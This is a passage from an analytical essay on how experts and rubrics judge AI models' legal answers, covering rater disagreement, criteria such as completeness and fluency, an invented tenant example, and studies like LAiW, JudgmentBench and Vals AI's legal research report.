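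Part of the disagreement arose because some markers were more severe than others across all their scripts. Albanese, in *Regrading Essays and MPTs*, calls this rater bias and treats it as one of several ways in which bar examiners misgrade. In Hufeld's data, this general severity accounts for only about 30% of the disagreement over a script. The rest comes from how individual markers reacted to particular scripts. For example, one marker gave two scripts their lowest marks and another script its highest.

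Pairwise comparison should remove the effect of an expert's severity, since a harsh expert is harsh on both answers, but a fixed reference brings back a similar effect. If every comparison is between a model's answer and a court's, an expert who thinks highly of courts will be hard on every model, and one who finds judgments badly written will be easy on them all. LAiW's experts differed by up to 68 points on the same model even though they were only comparing answers.

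### What research on comparative judgement adds

Educational researchers grade students' essays and portfolios using pairwise comparison and the Bradley–Terry model, a method they call comparative judgement. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 49 such assessments. Reliability was generally high but varied a good deal and depended on the number of comparisons. Reaching 0.70 took at least ten comparisons per piece of work.

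Each answer in LAiW received three comparisons, all against the same opponent, so a verdict on any one answer deserves little trust. Each model received 150 comparisons, but only three people made them, so the total is less reliable than its size suggests.

The usual reliability figures do not always reveal this problem. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, name two widely used measures. Scale separation reliability estimates how much of the spread in the fitted scores is real rather than noise. Split-halves reliability randomly divides the assessors into two groups, fits a scale to each group's verdicts, and checks how closely the scales match.

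*On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* notes earlier findings that scale separation can overestimate reliability when assessors have different ideas of what good work is. In law, for example, if half the judges reward caution and half reward a firm conclusion, thousands of verdicts can produce a precise scale that reflects neither half's views. A split-halves check is more likely to reveal this, because different random groups will contain different mixtures of the two kinds of judge. The rank correlations between LAiW's judges are a crude version of the same check, with one judge in each group, and they fell as low as 0.14 on court reasoning.

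### Mistake or difference of opinion?

Some disagreement is plain error, as when one judge notices that an answer cites the wrong article of the criminal code and another misses it. *SoK* reports that a review of the largest differences between professors' and a model's marks on American law exams found mistakes by both the professors and the model. Albanese thinks that most bar examiners give at least one paper the wrong grade on their first pass, partly because some have to mark hundreds or thousands under time pressure.

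Experts can also disagree when none of them has missed anything. Eric Posner, a law professor who worked on a study of exam marking, says in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that no exam has an objective grade, but that each probably has "a distribution of reasonable grades". On this view, two lawyers who disagree about a memo may both be judging it properly.

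Over 300 comparisons of court reasoning in LAiW, expert B gave the models 70 wins and expert C gave them 206. Random slips would largely average out over that many comparisons, so the two experts must have applied different standards. These standards need not reflect different views of the law. B might have called many pairs a tie, which LAiW recorded as a loss for the model, or might have cared more about exact citation. A panel could reduce both differences by agreeing on instructions and practising on a few examples. But practice should not change C's mind if C believed that courts should explain their reasons more fully than these courts did.

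Evaluators could separate slips from differences in standards by showing judges some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. Suppose a judge repeats her own verdict on 80% of pairs but agrees with a colleague on only 57%. If the two had the same standard and were equally prone to slips, they would also agree with each other about 80% of the time. The 23-point gap would therefore reflect different standards. Law professors are not fully consistent in their own marking either. The Chicago article compares how well a machine's marks match a professor's first marks with how well the professor's second marks of the same exams match them.

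It would also help if judges discussed the pairs they disagreed on, after recording their verdicts independently. Hufeld explains that in Bavaria's state law examinations, two examiners' marks are averaged if they are at most two points apart, and a third examiner is brought in if the gap is larger. LAiW's judges split on about 32 of the 50 court-reasoning questions for GPT-4. If judge B had pointed out a false citation and judge C had then changed the verdict, C's first verdict would have been an error. If C had still preferred GPT-4's passage after seeing the citation, the two judges would have differed about what matters.

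Pressing judges to agree has a drawback, however. Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2025), in *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, conclude that examiners mark more objectively with a points scheme, which in Hufeld's terms means that the mark depends less on who gives it. But if the scheme omits a good argument, examiners who follow it will all undervalue that argument. Where lawyers really hold different views, an evaluator should publish each judge's rate, as Dai and colleagues did. GPT-4's average of 38% hides the gap between B, who gave it 22%, and C, who gave it 58%.

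### Who counts as an expert?

An interval that generalises from a panel to other experts is valid only if the panel's members resemble those experts. Adding 30 more graduate students like LAiW's three would still measure only the standards of criminal-law students. Practising lawyers or judges might have different standards, for instance caring less about whether a passage looks complete and more about whether it would survive an appeal.

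LAiW's three judges agreed more on consultation than on court reasoning, even though the consultation questions were often outside their speciality. A judge who doesn't know the rules on civil liability can still tell whether a reply is clear and relevant, so the higher agreement may only mean that all three relied on qualities like these.

In Klein and Hart's study, two laymen also graded the law students' answers, and the laymen's average grades correlated 0.63 with the professors' average. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single professor's grades would correlate roughly 0.74 with the average of the other fifteen, so the two laymen came fairly close to one contracts professor. A judge can agree well with experts by recognising what good answers usually look like, and still miss the occasional polished answer that gets the law wrong.

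Seniority doesn't guarantee reliable verdicts. The sixteen contracts professors who judged Gemini were specialists with years of teaching experience, but they often disagreed. Hufeld included first-time markers because universities routinely employ them. Verhavert and colleagues found that experts and peers were both more likely than novices to reach the point where further comparisons hardly improve reliability. Advanced students may therefore judge some legal tasks consistently enough, though consistency wouldn't show that they notice the errors that matter.

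An evaluator can test that by planting errors. Before the real comparisons, each judge would read several pairs in which one answer is correct but less well written and the other contains a known mistake, such as a repealed provision, a missed time limit or a penalty outside the legal range. A criminal-law student who caught the mistakes in the civil questions would have shown that she was qualified to judge them, but one who kept choosing the better-written answer would not have, even if her verdicts closely matched her colleagues'.

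## What do completeness, relevance and fluency mean in a legal answer?

LAiW's judges had several criteria to weigh for each answer but recorded only a 1 or a 0. Dai and colleagues drew up the criteria with legal experts before the judging began.

| Task | Criterion | What the judge considers |
|---|---|---|
| Court reasoning | Completeness | Whether the passage has the full structure of legal reasoning and states an explicit penalty |
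| Court reasoning | Relevance | How closely the reasoning relates to the case |
| Court reasoning | Accuracy | Whether the passage invents facts, cites the wrong provisions or contains errors of usage |
| Consultation | Fluency | Whether the reply is smooth and coherent |
| Consultation | Relevance | Whether the reply fits the legal issues and legal practice |
| Consultation | Comprehensibility | "The level of understanding of legal issues" in the reply |

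Comprehensibility normally means that a reader can follow the text. The definition sounds more like a test of whether the reply shows an understanding of the law, and judges could have read it in either sense.

Under the completeness criterion, a passage that convicts the defendant but names no penalty is incomplete. This suits criminal judgments, but a model can meet the requirement by naming any penalty. In LAiW's automatic test of prison terms for injury and traffic cases, HanFei always chose one of the three available ranges but was right only 8% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. A judge should mark a wrong penalty down for accuracy but may not notice it.

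### Advice without an accuracy criterion

The consultation task has no accuracy criterion, although Dai and colleagues describe it as giving accurate, clear and reliable answers. They knew of such a criterion, since they describe an earlier Chinese framework in which GPT-3.5 scored answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity.

The judges could still penalise legal errors, because they had to choose the more satisfactory answer overall. But the criteria did not tell them to look for errors, and many questions were outside their own field, criminal law. GPT-4's 85% win rate on consultation is therefore good evidence that these judges liked its advice, but much weaker evidence that the advice was correct.

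Errors of this kind are common. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (Hu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models cited Chinese statutes correctly, counting a citation as correct only if the law's name, article number and content were right. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 16% of its citations right, and LexiLaw, one of the models in LAiW, got 18%. The researchers' best model, which they had trained to cite statutes, reached 38%.

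GPT-4o nevertheless scored 9.3 out of 10 for the truthfulness of its legal claims. The scale is lenient, since a claim that the relevant statute neither supports nor contradicts still gets six points. Even so, the two results suggest that a model can give sound advice but cite the wrong article for it. A lawyer citing the article in court needs both to be right, while a member of the public may care only about the advice.

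### A tenant's question

An invented case shows how much the other criteria leave open. A tenant moved out ten months ago and her landlord still has her deposit. He says she scratched the kitchen floor, but her photos show the scratches were there when she moved in. She mentions that he also raised the rent halfway through the contract, and asks whether she can get the deposit back.

In her country, a landlord can keep a deposit only if he proves that the tenant caused damage. Rent increases during a fixed contract are void. All claims from a tenancy expire a year after it ends, so she has two months left to sue. Here are three possible replies.

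| Reply | Text |
|---|---|
| Friendly | Yes, you have a strong case. Your landlord can keep the deposit only if he proves that you damaged the floor, and your photos suggest that you didn't. Send him a polite letter with copies of the photos and give him plenty of time to answer. If he still refuses, you can go to the small claims court. |
| Technical | The deposit is recoverable under section 12 unless the lessor proves damage attributable to the lessee. The mid-term rent increase is void under section 15 and the excess is likewise recoverable. Both claims become time-barred under section 30 one year after termination, so you must issue proceedings within two months. |
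| Brief | Sue in the small claims court within the next two months, or you will lose your right to the deposit. Take your photos with you. |

The friendly reply is the most pleasant to read, and it describes the rule on deposits correctly. But a tenant who follows it could wait too long and lose her money.

### Complete by whose list?

The friendly reply is a complete answer to the tenant's question, which was whether she could get the deposit back. It tells her that she can, why, and how to go about it. But it leaves out a lot that she needs to know, so by that standard it is badly incomplete.

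Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to compare pairs of long answers for *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. They define a complete answer as one that addresses every aspect of the question or provides all the information needed to clarify it, which allows both standards. Hu and colleagues expect an answer to deal with every issue the user raises. The tenant raised the rent increase but not the deadline, so a judge who applied this rule literally would mark the friendly reply down for ignoring the rent but not for ignoring the deadline.

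Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) take the list from a reference answer. Their *Pub-LawBench* measures how well models help the public with legal questions and documents. GPT-4o extracts n key points from the reference, k_1 to k_n, and checks whether each one follows from the model's text G. The score is the share of points covered:

S = (1/n) × Σ I(k_i ∈ G),

where I is 1 if the text covers the point and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the reference for the tenant's question has four points: the landlord must prove damage, the photos are evidence, the claim expires in two months, and she can sue. The friendly reply leaves out the deadline, the technical one the photos, and the brief one the burden of proof. All three score 75%, although only the friendly reply's omission is likely to cost her the deposit.

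The technical reply gets no credit for spotting the void rent increase, because the reference doesn't mention it. A reply would also lose nothing by adding a paragraph on a tenant's right to repairs, which is useless to someone who has moved out. A human judge could credit the rent point and ignore or penalise the paragraph on repairs. But a judge in a hurry may notice only that one reply covers more topics.

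Lawyers usually give some issues more weight than others. *SoK* reports that graders of law essays reward the treatment of major issues more than minor ones. It also explains that an early conclusion can make it unnecessary to address later issues. If the tenant had moved out two years ago, a reply could tell her that her claim had expired and stop there. It would be complete without mentioning the floor, unless she had also asked for a view on that.

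In a pairwise comparison, the more complete answer can still lack the most important point. An expert in the study by Xu and colleagues compared two explanations of why people go bald on top of the head. The expert chose the one with two causes over the one with a single theory, but observed that genes cause most baldness and that neither answer mentioned them.

### Relevant to the question or to the client?

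The tenant didn't ask about the rent increase, but a lawyer who read her message and didn't mention it would be letting the landlord keep her money. The technical reply goes off topic if relevance means answering her question, but if relevance means dealing with her legal position, it is the only one of the three replies that fully addresses it.

LAiW's definition for consultation leans towards the client's position, because it includes how well the reply fits legal practice. On that reading, the friendly reply's advice to give the landlord plenty of time is a fault of relevance. For court reasoning, the definition mentions only relevance to the case, which is reasonable because a court normally decides the claims before it and doesn't look for others the parties might have made.

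Zheng and colleagues give a similar example, in which a tenant asks whether she can stop paying rent until her landlord fixes a broken heater. A lawyer might begin by classifying the landlord's breach. The reply they consider useful to the public goes beyond her yes-or-no question and tells her how to protect herself, by sending a written notice with a seven-day deadline and paying the rent into an escrow account, where a third party holds it, instead of just stopping payment.

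Relevance can also refer to the law an answer cites. Hu and colleagues used this meaning when they had GPT-4-turbo, another OpenAI model, compare pairs of answers. The model scored each answer on the following scheme and chose the one with the higher total.

| Criterion | Maximum | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | The answer solves the user's problem |
| Relevance of legal provisions | 2 | The provisions strongly support the advice |
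| Completeness | 2 | The answer deals with everything the user asked |

The judge was instructed to ignore whether a provision was real when scoring its relevance. An answer that cites no law gets one point for relevance, and an answer that cites an invented but fitting provision can get two. If the two answers are otherwise equal, the one with the invented citation wins the comparison.

Hu and colleagues measured false citations separately, so readers have to look beyond the win rates to see the problem. Their best model won or tied more than 75% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. They had trained it to cite provisions, so a scheme that gives a quarter of its points for appropriate provisions may have favoured it.

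### Fluent to whom?

A tenant would probably find the friendly reply the easiest to read. A lawyer might prefer the technical one, which identifies the rules precisely and gives section numbers to check. A tenant who doesn't know the term "time-barred" could miss the most important part of the message.

LAiW's consultation replies were meant for the public, but law students judged them. The students could assess whether a reply was grammatical and well organised, but because they already knew the vocabulary, they were less suited to judging whether someone without legal training would understand it.

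*Pub-LawBench* has a related problem. Zheng and colleagues designed it for lay users and criticise other benchmarks for favouring outputs full of jargon, yet one of their own measures gives higher scores to texts with a greater proportion and variety of legal terms. The technical reply would probably beat the friendly one on this measure, though the measure makes up only a fifth of one of the three main scores. Human graders can also favour jargon, since *SoK* cites research in which law grades rose with the amount of it.

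One expert in the study by Xu and colleagues compared two explanations of the filibuster, a way of delaying a vote by talking. The expert rejected one as too informal because it contained the words "to shut him up". Many of the study's questions came from a forum where people ask for explanations that a five-year-old could follow, and the informal phrase may have suited those readers better. Experts need to know who the reader is to judge fluency consistently.

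### Where the criteria overlap

The friendly reply omits the deadline, which could count against it under almost any criterion. The omission makes the reply incomplete. The advice to wait is impractical, so it fits legal practice badly. That advice also suggests a poor understanding of the issues, which may be what "comprehensibility" means in LAiW. A strict judge could even call the reply inaccurate, since it implies that the tenant can sue whenever the landlord finally refuses.

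Evaluators also classify the same mistake differently. Hu and colleagues list five kinds of hallucination: a wrong law name, a wrong article number, an invented provision, a real provision unrelated to the issue, and advice that contradicts the law. If an answer about inheritance cited a road safety rule, they would therefore treat the citation as a hallucination. Under LAiW's criteria for court reasoning, it could be a fault of relevance, accuracy, or both.

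When a score treats overlapping criteria as separate and equal, it can credit an answer several times for one property, which gives that property extra weight (*Not All Criteria Matter*, 2026). Minor criteria can also outweigh an important one. In one of the paper's examples, an answer that gets the capital of France wrong scores higher than a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

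LAiW's consultation criteria can lead to the same problem. A judge who takes comprehensibility to mean ease of reading will reward clear prose under two of the three criteria, and none of the three directly measures whether the advice is right. Such a judge would rate the friendly reply very highly.

Judges can also fail to keep the criteria separate. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) found that crowdworkers' ratings varied less when they assessed several criteria at once, probably because of a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every rating. A law student who enjoys reading an answer may therefore overrate its relevance.

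### The weights in the judge's head

Judges who agree about each criterion can still disagree about which answer is better. For example, three judges could give the replies to the tenant the same scores out of ten and still prefer different replies.

| Reply | Completeness | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Technical | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Brief | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Each judge puts 60% of the weight on a different criterion and 20% on each of the other two. For example, the judge who cares most about fluency gives the friendly reply a score of 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.2.

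| Judge's main criterion | Friendly | Technical | Brief | Preferred order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 5.6 | 7.4 | 4.8 | Technical, friendly, brief |
| Relevance | 5.2 | 6.6 | 7.2 | Brief, technical, friendly |
| Fluency | 7.2 | 5.0 | 6.0 | Friendly, brief, technical |

If the judges vote on each pair, the technical reply beats the friendly one by two votes to one, the friendly reply beats the brief one, and the brief reply beats the technical one. A single judge who counted criteria would get the same circular result, as in the earlier example with court reasoning. Here, though, each judge ranks the replies consistently, and the result becomes circular only when the panel votes.

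The choice of reference again determines the ranking. With the technical reply as the reference, the brief reply has a win rate of 67% and the friendly reply 33%, although two of the three judges prefer the friendly reply to the brief one.

Giving the criteria different weights may also explain part of the gap between LAiW's judges B and C over Fuzi-Mingcha's court reasoning. They might have disagreed about how accurate its passages were, or only about how much accuracy mattered.

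A study of academic reviewing suggests how much evaluators' private weights can matter. Reviewers for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, rated each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation and also gave an overall rating. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) estimated how reviewers as a group turned the three scores into the overall rating, then measured how far each reviewer departed from the group pattern. In a simplified model of the conference, removing these departures would have changed nearly 16% of decisions on papers.

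Nobody has made the same estimate for legal answers, and LAiW's data do not allow it because the judges recorded no scores for single criteria. Even with such scores, the weighted sum that researchers usually fit might not match how lawyers judge answers, because it lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. A lawyer may reject any reply that omits a deadline, however well it reads.

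Kitch and Shah prove that fitting a weighted sum to judgements that don't follow one can reverse which of two criteria appears more important. Their own method assumes only that a better score on one criterion never makes the overall rating worse.

### Setting the weights in advance

Some evaluators state their weights. Hu and colleagues use a scheme that gives half its eight points to helpfulness. Zheng and colleagues combine three measures into a score for what they call legal normativity, roughly the legal reliability of a text. Citation accuracy and logical consistency each count twice as much as professional terminology. They compared these 2:2:1 weights with alternatives such as 1:1:1 and 3:1:1 and kept the weights whose scores correlated best with expert judgement (0.94).

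The benchmark's other two main scores are content relevance and format usability. Content relevance is the coverage of key points described above, so despite its name it measures completeness. Format usability combines correct document structure with similarity in meaning to the reference. Scoring structure makes sense for a court filing, where a missing section can be a serious defect, but a letter of advice has no fixed form.

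Comparing responses on criteria in a fixed order avoids the need for numerical weights. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses this approach to produce training data for models that learn to score legal answers. When the source material contains the answer, responses are compared first on whether they attempt one, then on whether the source supports everything in them, then on correctness, and finally on completeness. The first difference decides the comparison. When the source material does not contain the answer, a response that declines to answer beats one that tries.

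Comparing responses on the criteria in a fixed order cannot produce circular preferences as long as each response has a consistent grade on each criterion. But it can produce many ties, and the method yielded a preference in only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. It is also rigid, because a trivial difference in correctness outweighs a large one in completeness.

Hany and colleagues took a similar approach with a model judge that compared answers about contracts without a reference. They ranked its criteria by importance, with factual correctness first and clarity as the least important tiebreaker. An answer with one wrong fact lost to an answer with all its facts right. The friendly reply would therefore lose to a factually correct answer if it told the tenant that she had three years to sue. The judge might not penalize it for leaving the deadline out, because completeness covered only what the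 question asked.

Dai and colleagues did not tell their judges how to rank or weight completeness, relevance and fluency. They think the judges relied more on fluency in consultation, which is plausible, but they inferred this from which models won.

### The reasons experts give

Xu and colleagues recruited 13 experts, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field, and asked them to write a paragraph explaining each choice. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Most of the answers came from the discussion site Reddit, and the rest from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers then analysed 50 of the experts' explanations alongside 50 that crowdworkers had written for an earlier OpenAI project.

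The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers were more likely than experts to choose an answer for being concise or specific. But in both groups, ease of understanding decided the choice most often.

This gives some support for including both fluency and accuracy among the criteria. The comparison between the groups is loose, though, because they judged different questions. The form also prompted the experts to comment on factual errors, unanswered parts of the question, irrelevant material and ease of reading, so it probably influenced how often they mentioned each one. Only one of the 13 experts judged legal questions, and preferred GPT-3's answer to the human one in nine cases out of ten. One person's judgments are far too little evidence to show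 what lawyers in general care about.

Experts' explanations of their votes are most useful where they disagreed. Two physics experts compared answers about how a loudspeaker produces several frequencies at once. One rejected an analogy with ocean waves because sound waves move differently, while the other preferred the same answer because the analogy made it easy to picture. They could have agreed on all the physics and still voted differently, since one was judging accuracy and the other ease of understanding.

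A lawyer with two drafts of a letter has to decide which is better overall, because the client receives only one. Xu and colleagues therefore go too far for legal work when they conclude that conflicts between qualities such as completeness and conciseness make an overall score for answer quality meaningless. But the physics example shows that an overall verdict is much more informative with a reason attached.

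*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) provides more recent evidence from financial advice, which, like legal advice, clients often cannot check. Participants ranked three pieces of advice in the style of an expert, an AI system and an online community, and selected the criteria they had used.

| Criterion | Share of participants who selected it |
|---|---|
| Clear reasoning | 65.6% |
| Ease of reading and understanding | 60.0% |
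| Relevance to the situation | 53.3% |
| Acknowledgement of risks and uncertainties | 50.9% |
| Displayed source of the advice | 7.0% |

A reader can judge all of the top four criteria from the text without knowing whether the advice is correct. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but the low figure for the source fits the rankings, which did not differ detectably when the researchers changed or removed the source labels. Acknowledging risk is also on the list, although none of LAiW's criteria mentions it. A lawyer would usually want a client to know that a court might see the matter differently.

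LAiW's judges, who were already entering a 1 or a 0 in a spreadsheet for each verdict, could easily have added a letter for the criterion that decided it. If most of GPT-4's consultation wins had been marked F for fluency, Dai and colleagues would have had direct evidence for their explanation.

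## Is one overall preference better than a scored checklist?

A letter beside each verdict would give readers one reason for it, while a rubric gives many more. A rubric for the tenant's question might award two points for the deadline, one for the burden of proof and one for the photos. The friendly reply would score two out of four, and anyone who disputed that score could see where it lost points.

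A scored checklist matters most when someone has a right to reasons. *SoK* explains that German examiners owe candidates the essential reasons for a grade and must not mark a defensible solution wrong. It recommends rubrics mainly because other people can check the standard, how the grader applied it, and the final decision. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that scoring two answers on the same rubric also yields a preference between them, whereas a preference does not reveal which criteria either answer met.

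The case for comparison starts with the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 observation that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they rate one thing alone. Lawyers may also recognise qualities they could not have listed beforehand, such as persuasive force or good strategy. A checklist is poorly suited to much legal work because, as Guha (2026) argues in *LegalBench2*, the quality of that work is a matter of degree and experts may reasonably disagree about which response is better.

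### How JudgmentBench tested both methods

Yang and colleagues tried both methods on 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Lawyers who had worked at large firms wrote the tasks, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation. One task is to rewrite a contract clause in the client's favour, and another is to write questions for a client who has just been sued. Each task has its own expert-written rubric of 2 to 26 criteria, which awards points for substance, structure and style and deducts them for faults such as invented material.

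Nobody has an independent measure of how good a legal memo is, so the researchers created the differences in quality themselves. They had Claude Opus 4.6 do every task at three quality levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The prompt applied the level to six dimensions at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. They generated 50 versions for each task and level so the results would not depend on one unusually good or bad output.

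The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms and took part through pro bono programmes there, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better output in each of the three possible pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. No lawyer used both methods on the same task, so we cannot tell from the data whether a lawyer's preferences match her own scores.

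A method does well on this test if it puts the outputs in the intended order. The researchers measured this in two ways. First, they calculated the share of individual judgements that favoured the output from the higher level. For rubrics, they compared the scores that a lawyer gave to two outputs and counted a tie as half a success. Second, they pooled all the lawyers' judgements on each task to rank the outputs, using average scores for rubrics and the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons. They then correlated this ranking with the intended order.

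| | Comparisons | Rubrics | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% | 50% |
| Average rank correlation after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "intermediate" after pooling | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes | |

Comparisons did better on both measures and took less than half the time. The gap of 12.7 points in single judgements has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 18.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

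But the saving shrinks as the number of outputs grows. Six outputs need six scores, or 15 comparisons to cover every pair, and at the median times either would take just under half an hour. Comparing each answer only with a reference, as LAiW did, avoids this. Some of the lawyers' comparisons were also quick because they had already read the texts, since by the third pair a lawyer had seen both outputs.

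A scored checklist, however, requires somebody to write the rubric. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took about four attorney-hours per item, including the question, a model answer and a rubric. An evaluator who asks for one overall preference doesn't need the rubric, but still has to pay for a human reference answer if they want one.

### Did the lawyers agree?

Yang and colleagues compared each lawyer's preference with the majority choice of the other lawyers who judged the same two levels on the same task. The preference matched the majority choice in 66.2% of cases. The lawyers generally saw different versions of the outputs, so this figure measures agreement on which level was better. Two lawyers reading identical texts might have agreed more often.

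The 66.2% and 66.9% figures are close because most majorities favoured the higher level, so a lawyer who sided with the majority usually also matched the intended order. Any two lawyers chose the same level 55.3% of the time, compared with about 56% expected by chance if each independently chose the higher level 66.9% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²). The lawyers therefore shared a modest general preference for the higher levels, but these figures provide no evidence that they agreed on particular tasks beyond that.

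This study has too few repeated comparisons to show which method makes lawyers more consistent. In 206 cases, more than one lawyer scored the same output, with a reliability of 0.44, but only three pairs of outputs were compared more than once.

### How 66.9% becomes 0.908

A success rate of 66.9% means a single lawyer went against the intended order about one time in three. A correlation of 0.908 sounds much better because it describes the combined verdict of many lawyers, with an average of 17 judging each pair of levels on each task. If their verdicts are independent and each has a 66.9% chance of being right, a majority of the 17 will be right about 93% of the time.

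The table gives, for each panel size, the chance that a majority is right. It also treats the rubric scores as votes, although the researchers averaged them.

| Judgements pooled | Each right 66.9% of the time (comparisons) | Each right 54.2% of the time (rubrics) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 54% |
| 3 (as in LAiW) | 74% | 56% |
| 17 | 93% | 64% |
| 51 | 99% | 73% |

Pooling widened the gap between the methods from 13 points to 29. Rank correlation exaggerates the gap further, because with three outputs and no ties the correlation for one task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The 0.908 is the relevant figure for an evaluator who plans to rank models with a large panel, but a law firm partner who asks one colleague which of two drafts is better should expect a result closer to 66.9%.

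As with AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers, pooling judgments does not remove a preference that most judges share. The output from the higher level was nearly always longer, and a follow-up with the lengths reversed suggests that length explains much of the lawyers' preference. With rubrics, adding lawyers does not make up for a rubric that omits the qualities that distinguish the outputs, because the average scores converge on the ranking that the rubric produces.

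### Were the rubrics measuring the right thing?

The rubrics left out a good deal. Yang and colleagues found that outputs from two different quality levels earned the same number of points on the same criterion in about three quarters of cases. Between "excellent" and "intermediate" outputs, the excellent one earned more points in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%.

All three outputs came from the same model working with the same documents, so they probably covered many of the same points. The prompts changed how well the model treated those points. If a criterion awards a point for naming the right filing form, an answer that also explains the choice carefully gets the same point as one that only names the form. The researchers examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and could match 80% to their six dimensions, but mostly to completeness. Analytical depth and nuance therefore had little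 influence on the total score.

Deductions were not the main problem. Without them, average scores put "excellent" above "intermediate" on 19 tasks instead of 17.

The study tried only one rubric per task, and a different set of rubrics might have done much better. *RubricBench* (2026) asked two people with experience of evaluating language models to use a rubric to choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs. They were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with model-written ones. Those tasks were not legal, and people wrote Harvey's rubrics, but the 31-point difference shows how much accuracy depends on the rubric. It is more than twice the gap between the two methods in JudgmentBench.

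The intended order is also open to question, because telling a model to be excellent doesn't guarantee a better memo. A lawyer who rightly preferred the "good" version to the "excellent" one was counted as wrong. An attorney with over 30 years' experience did think the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred the higher of two neighbouring levels in 69 and 67 of 100 trials. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience matched the intended order in 74.3% of comparisons, but those with 20 years or more did so in only 55.7%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, who may have been in a hurry and may also have wanted something other than what the prompts produced.

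All six dimensions rose and fell together, so the lawyers did not have to weigh one against another. The replies to the tenant were harder to judge because the technical one was the most complete and the friendly one was the most readable. *SoK* objects that real answers differ in the issues they address, which a rubric is designed to detect. Yang and colleagues generated outputs that were strong on some dimensions and weak on others, but had only a model judge them.

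Finally, the experiment compared three versions of Claude's work and none by a lawyer, so it cannot show which method is better for comparing a model with a human reference. A lawyer's memo and a model's may differ in ways that these outputs did not. For example, one might cite a case that doesn't exist. Judges might catch this more often with a rubric that requires them to check every citation than in a two-minute comparison. The researchers could test this by planting false citations in some of the "excellent" outputs and counting how many each method catches.

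JudgmentBench therefore gives good evidence that lawyers comparing two texts can notice an overall difference that an expert-written checklist misses. It is much less certain that the difference was in legal quality.

### A win rate from rubric scores

An evaluator can also get something like a win rate from rubric scores by scoring the model's answer and the reference separately, then counting the questions on which the model scored higher. Yang and colleagues calculated the 54.2% for rubrics in much the same way.

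Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the full report of its legal research study, includes such a figure. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. The lawyers in the control group had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two other lawyers or law librarians then scored each anonymised answer. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the control group scored 69%. The products' average score was higher than the lawyers' on 150 of the 200 questions (75%).

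This doesn't mean that experts preferred the AI answers in 75% of comparisons, since nobody was asked to choose. The result depends on how Vals AI weighted accuracy, sources and suitability (50%, 40% and 10%). Suppose two answers to the same question receive these marks:

| | Accuracy (out of 3) | Sources (out of 3) | Suitability (out of 2) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 73% |
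| Answer B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 78% |

B has the higher total score, but under Vals AI's guidance, an accuracy mark of 2 means that the answer misinterprets something, gets a fact wrong or leaves something out. Many lawyers would rather have A, which is right about the law, and look up better sources themselves.

The evaluators also used the reference answers as a key, and the lawyers' short answers sometimes left out points in it. One question was whether the US Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits. The lawyers scored 18% and the AI products between 80% and 100%, largely because the lawyers did not explain the exceptions. An expert would probably have preferred the AI answers to this question too. But Vals AI thinks that brevity lowered the lawyers' scores more generally, and a busy client might prefer a short, correct answer to a long one that covers everything in the key.

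Averaging makes scores and win rates even harder to compare. Each score combined at least two evaluators' marks, and the 75% also combined four products. A win rate counts single verdicts on one model. JudgmentBench shows that pooling can turn a modest lead in single verdicts into a large one.

Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. Vals AI reports that the products led by an average of 31 points where they beat the lawyers, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they beat the products. If the products led on 150 questions and the lawyers on the other 50, the products' overall lead would be (150 × 31 − 50 × 9) / 200 = 21 points. In the overall scores, their lead is between 5 and 9 points. Vals AI must have calculated the margins, and perhaps the 75%, in some other way that the report doesn't explain.

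Even when evaluators agree on a rubric, the result depends on how they combine the points. Drozdov and colleagues' newer benchmark, also from Vals AI, has 413 research questions. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and all its citations check out. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 13 tested models by that standard, earned 85.4% of the available points but answered only 42.9% of the questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 85.6% of the points but answered 38.5% of the questions correctly.

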